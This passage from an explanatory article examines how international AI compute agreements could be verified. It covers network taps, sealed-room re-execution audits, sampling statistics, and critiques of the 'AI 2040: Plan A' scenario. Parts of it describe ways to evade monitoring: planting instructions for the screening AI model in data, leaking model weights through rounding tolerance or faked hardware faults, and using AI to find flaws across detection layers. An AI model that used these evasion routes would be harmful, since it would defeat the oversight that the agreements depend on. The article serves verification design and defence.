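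Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the data centre.

1. The question enters a group of chips, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap hashes the data in batches, with no record of where one answer ends and the next begins.
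2. The owner and the verifier both store the hashes and their times of arrival. The owner also keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the owner's building. The room holds at least three computer systems: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
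4. The owner sends the matching data into the room, with the model and the settings it used. Each system hashes the data and compares the result with the stored hashes.
5. Each system runs the job again. Fast AI chips do the computing, but they receive only the question, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat the owner's answer. A small, simple computer compares the two answers.
6. Screening software checks the job against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
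7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, while the owner's models and its customers' data stay inside.

An owner who cannot produce data that matches a hash has failed the audit. If the second run gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate. An owner can cheat with little risk if every mismatch can be blamed on a faulty memory chip, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to find out beforehand which errors normally occur and to agree on how to investigate.

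The second run has to reproduce the first exactly, but chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The owner therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment.

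### How many checks are enough

The verifier can audit only a tiny fraction of the traffic. Let *x* be the share of the traffic that is illicit, and suppose that a check always recognises illicit traffic when it lands on some. One random check comes back clean with probability 1 − *x*, and *n* checks all come back clean with probability

(1 − *x*)ⁿ

To find the largest share that could plausibly escape, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

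*n* × ln(1 − *x*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *x*, ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x*, so

*x* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is illicit. If the true share were higher, all *n* checks would come back clean less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean random checks | Illicit share ruled out with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
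| 100 | above 2.95 per cent |
| 300 | above 0.99 per cent |
| 1,000 | above 0.30 per cent |
| 10,000 | above 0.03 per cent |

The chance of detection does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so 300 checks are as informative for a data centre with a billion requests a day as for one with a million. Checks also add up over time. If 0.03 per cent of the traffic is illicit, 300 checks a day have only a 9 per cent chance of catching it on the first day, but a 99.97 per cent chance of catching it within 90 days.

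The rule limits only the illicit share of traffic, and a training run may need too little traffic to exceed that limit. Suppose the owner secretly trains a one-terabyte model for 120 days and then sends it out in one go. If the other chips are answering customers, 20,000 chips might send about 8 gigabytes a second, so the model would take up only about two minutes' worth of traffic in four months, or 0.0012 per cent. With 300 checks a day, the verifier has about a 35 per cent chance of checking some of that traffic, and with 10,000 a day it is practically certain to. The verifier can also use the manifest to pick out large files. It can also add up the declared jobs to see whether they would have kept the chips busy, which Cankaya calls resource accounting.

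The same arithmetic helps smugglers. Suppose a country has imported a million AI chips, and inspectors visit 300 of them at random. If a government-backed scheme has diverted 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If a smuggler has diverted 64, they have less than a 2 per cent chance, and would need about 47,000 visits to reach 95 per cent. A remote location check suits export control better because it can cover every chip. But a smuggler who defeats that check may face no other, so in that case the fourth premise roughly holds.

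### Where AI could help the owner

However good the owner's AI is, it cannot predict a truly random choice that the verifier has not yet made. It also cannot realistically find false data that matches a hash the verifier already has, unless somebody discovers a flaw in the hash function. The 3/*n* rule therefore holds whoever has the better AI, provided that each check identifies illicit traffic.

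AI may weaken that condition. If a check recognises an illicit job only with probability *q*, the rule becomes

*x* ≈ 3/(*qn*)

If AI helps the owner disguise illicit jobs so well that checks detect only one in ten, 10,000 clean checks rule out an illicit share above 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If the disguise always works, clean checks put no limit on the illicit share.

The sealed room could reproduce a disguised job perfectly. For example, the owner might run an approved model on innocent-looking questions and use the answers to train a forbidden model elsewhere. Cankaya considers using approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, because every technical detail in the manifest can be true. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a second run as an unsolved problem.

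With millions of jobs to screen, the verifier will mostly rely on an AI model to judge what such a job was for. The owner can try to mislead the model, for example by hiding instructions to it in the data. But the verifier can go back to old hashes and demand the data again, so a job disguised in 2028 has to get past the screening software of 2035, and the cheater has to guess what future AI will be able to detect. This helps the verifier only while the owner has to keep the data, and a violation discovered after seven years may already have done its harm.

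The owner can also try to get results out without the tap recording them as data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that removes many hidden channels from network traffic, and estimates what would still get through. The largest remaining channel is in the model's answers. If the second run has to tolerate small rounding differences, the owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The 20,000 chips would need about 23 days. Both figures are for chips that are fully busy and an owner who controls every answer. If second runs were exact, this channel would nearly disappear.

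The other channels are much smaller. An owner of 200,000 chips could signal about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware breakdowns partway through an answer. Leaking the same model at that rate would take about 20 million years. Chips can also leak data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking the model would take about 250 years.

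A page of text, however, would take less than half a minute. If AI models inside the data centre do secret research and find a better way to train models, the owner may need to get out only a page describing it. Better AI therefore makes small leaks more valuable, even if they get no larger. One countermeasure is to make the owner periodically fill all the memory with random data and then answer questions about it, which leaves no space for secret work. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its storage drives.

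Flaws in the taps are the most familiar target. Cankaya wants each tap to have fixed logic and no software, which makes it a good candidate for formal proof. An attack would have to make the tap produce false hashes that still match plausible data in a later audit, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if the owner switched the tap off. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their gateway, and they want security specialists to attack it once they do. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that guards, cameras and inspections leave no other way out of the building.

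Builders may eventually be able to replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove it ran a job as claimed without revealing the data. These proofs are slow. The published system zkLLM takes about 13 minutes on one GPU to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of jobs, and Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out an illicit share above 0.028 per cent. However, leading models are much larger, and current systems do not reproduce the chips' exact rounding. Making the proofs faster is a mathematical problem with an easily measured result, so AI could plausibly help the builders a good deal.

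### Six layers of detection

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
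| Analog sensors | Power use and other measurements, compared with the declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for third parties to confirm |

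A complete layer would confirm the declared work, rule out undeclared work in known and hidden data centres, and check that the declared models and data obey the rules. The cheater can choose which of these tasks to attack. If the layers together would catch 83 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheater would build a hidden one and face a 40 per cent chance of detection.

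Suppose verifiers use five layers because the existing chips lack good security features. Each layer has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the total chance of detection is 83 per cent. Now suppose AI helps the cheater halve each layer's chance, to 15 per cent. All five then miss with probability 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, and the total chance of detection falls to 56 per cent. These chances are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Under the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, a 56 per cent chance would still deter the state that stood to gain $20 billion and lose $50 billion.

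### One AI against every layer

The calculation multiplies the chances of getting past each layer, which is correct only if getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. A single AI model that is good at finding flaws could break this assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the cheater's AI finds a way past all five layers, and that otherwise it finds nothing and each layer has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. Each layer's chance of detection still averages 15 per cent, but the overall chance falls from 56 per cent to about 42 per cent. Adding more layers of the same kind would never raise it above 50 per cent.

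Some layers share weaknesses. Taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record, so one flaw in the analysis software might defeat both. The layers that rely on people seem safer, because an AI model that finds flaws in that software would not stop a whistleblower from coming forward.

But AI can weaken those layers without finding any flaws, because it may let a secret project use fewer people. Suppose 500 employees know about a violation, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 10 per cent. There would also be fewer people for inspectors to interview or spies to recruit.

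Testing is the only way to find out how much the layers' weaknesses overlap. Lucid Computing, which works on verification for AI chips, has a testbed with a government-funded red team whose job is to attack the system. A literature search found no published results from the testbed. The most useful result would compare how many layers the same team gets past with and without a strong AI model.

### Chips that nobody declared

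A state can avoid the taps and the audits by training on chips outside the declared data centres. Five thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 7 megawatts, and an ordinary factory could draw as much. The state could also spread the chips over many small sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging updates only occasionally. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained this way on about 20 groups of chips. It is far smaller than the leading models, and nobody has shown that the method works as well with thousands of groups.

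Scattered sites make data centres harder to find, which is a good reason to track the chips themselves. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make the best ones, so a verifier can compare what the factories produced with what the declared data centres contain. AI can help with this by matching sales, customs and electricity records and by searching satellite pictures for unusual cooling equipment. It can also help a smuggler write convincing false records. But a verifier who can count the chips in person can still discover that some are missing, and AI does not remove that advantage.

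The amount of computing a dangerous model needs is harder to control. Suppose a state has hidden 1.5 per cent of all chips, and better algorithms halve the computing that a given model needs every year. After about six years, the hidden chips could train any model that all the chips together could have trained at the start. If AI speeds up research so that each halving takes four months, this would take about two years. The halving rates are invented, and the hidden project would have to learn of each improvement. Some of its chips would also fail and be hard to replace. Still, AI could defeat a limit on computing this way without anyone breaking a chip or a tap.

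### *AI 2040: Plan A* and its critics

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed recent attempt to quantify how much a state could gain by hiding chips. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build an AI that could give it a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

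The decade follows largely from the difference in computing power. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The plan also tries to make progress by adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm more easily than a chip factory. The forecasters accept that the arrangement has a time limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements that do not depend on trust become impossible once the kind of hardware a university owns can train a dangerous model.

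Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether verification could be fast and reliable enough. If AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, a violation that takes several days to detect may be over before anyone responds, or the cheater may have copied the model elsewhere. Forethought expects it to be especially difficult to make verification highly reliable if the cheater can use millions of human-expert-level AIs to search for flaws in it.

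Random audits could at least raise an alarm quickly. A verifier that audited traffic as it came in, at 10,000 checks a day, would take about two and a half hours on average to find illicit traffic that made up 0.1 per cent of the total. Ruling out a malfunction could easily take the several days that Forethought worries about. The project's list of further work on *Plan A* includes speeding up two technologies that might help find covert projects: AI auditors that keep confidential data private, and lie detectors. The project supports lie detectors only if their development is open enough that no single government or company can control them.

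Forethought proposes that AIs worldwide should have guardrails that stop them from searching for flaws in verification. These guardrails might stop a smuggler who rents access to a model. They would do less against anyone who downloads an open-weight model, since users can often train them away, or against a state that builds its own models, since it can leave them out. If nearly all AI ran in monitored data centres, auditors could look for such searches among the jobs they sample. A cheating state would then have to run its search on hidden chips, which it could not use at the same time to train the forbidden model.
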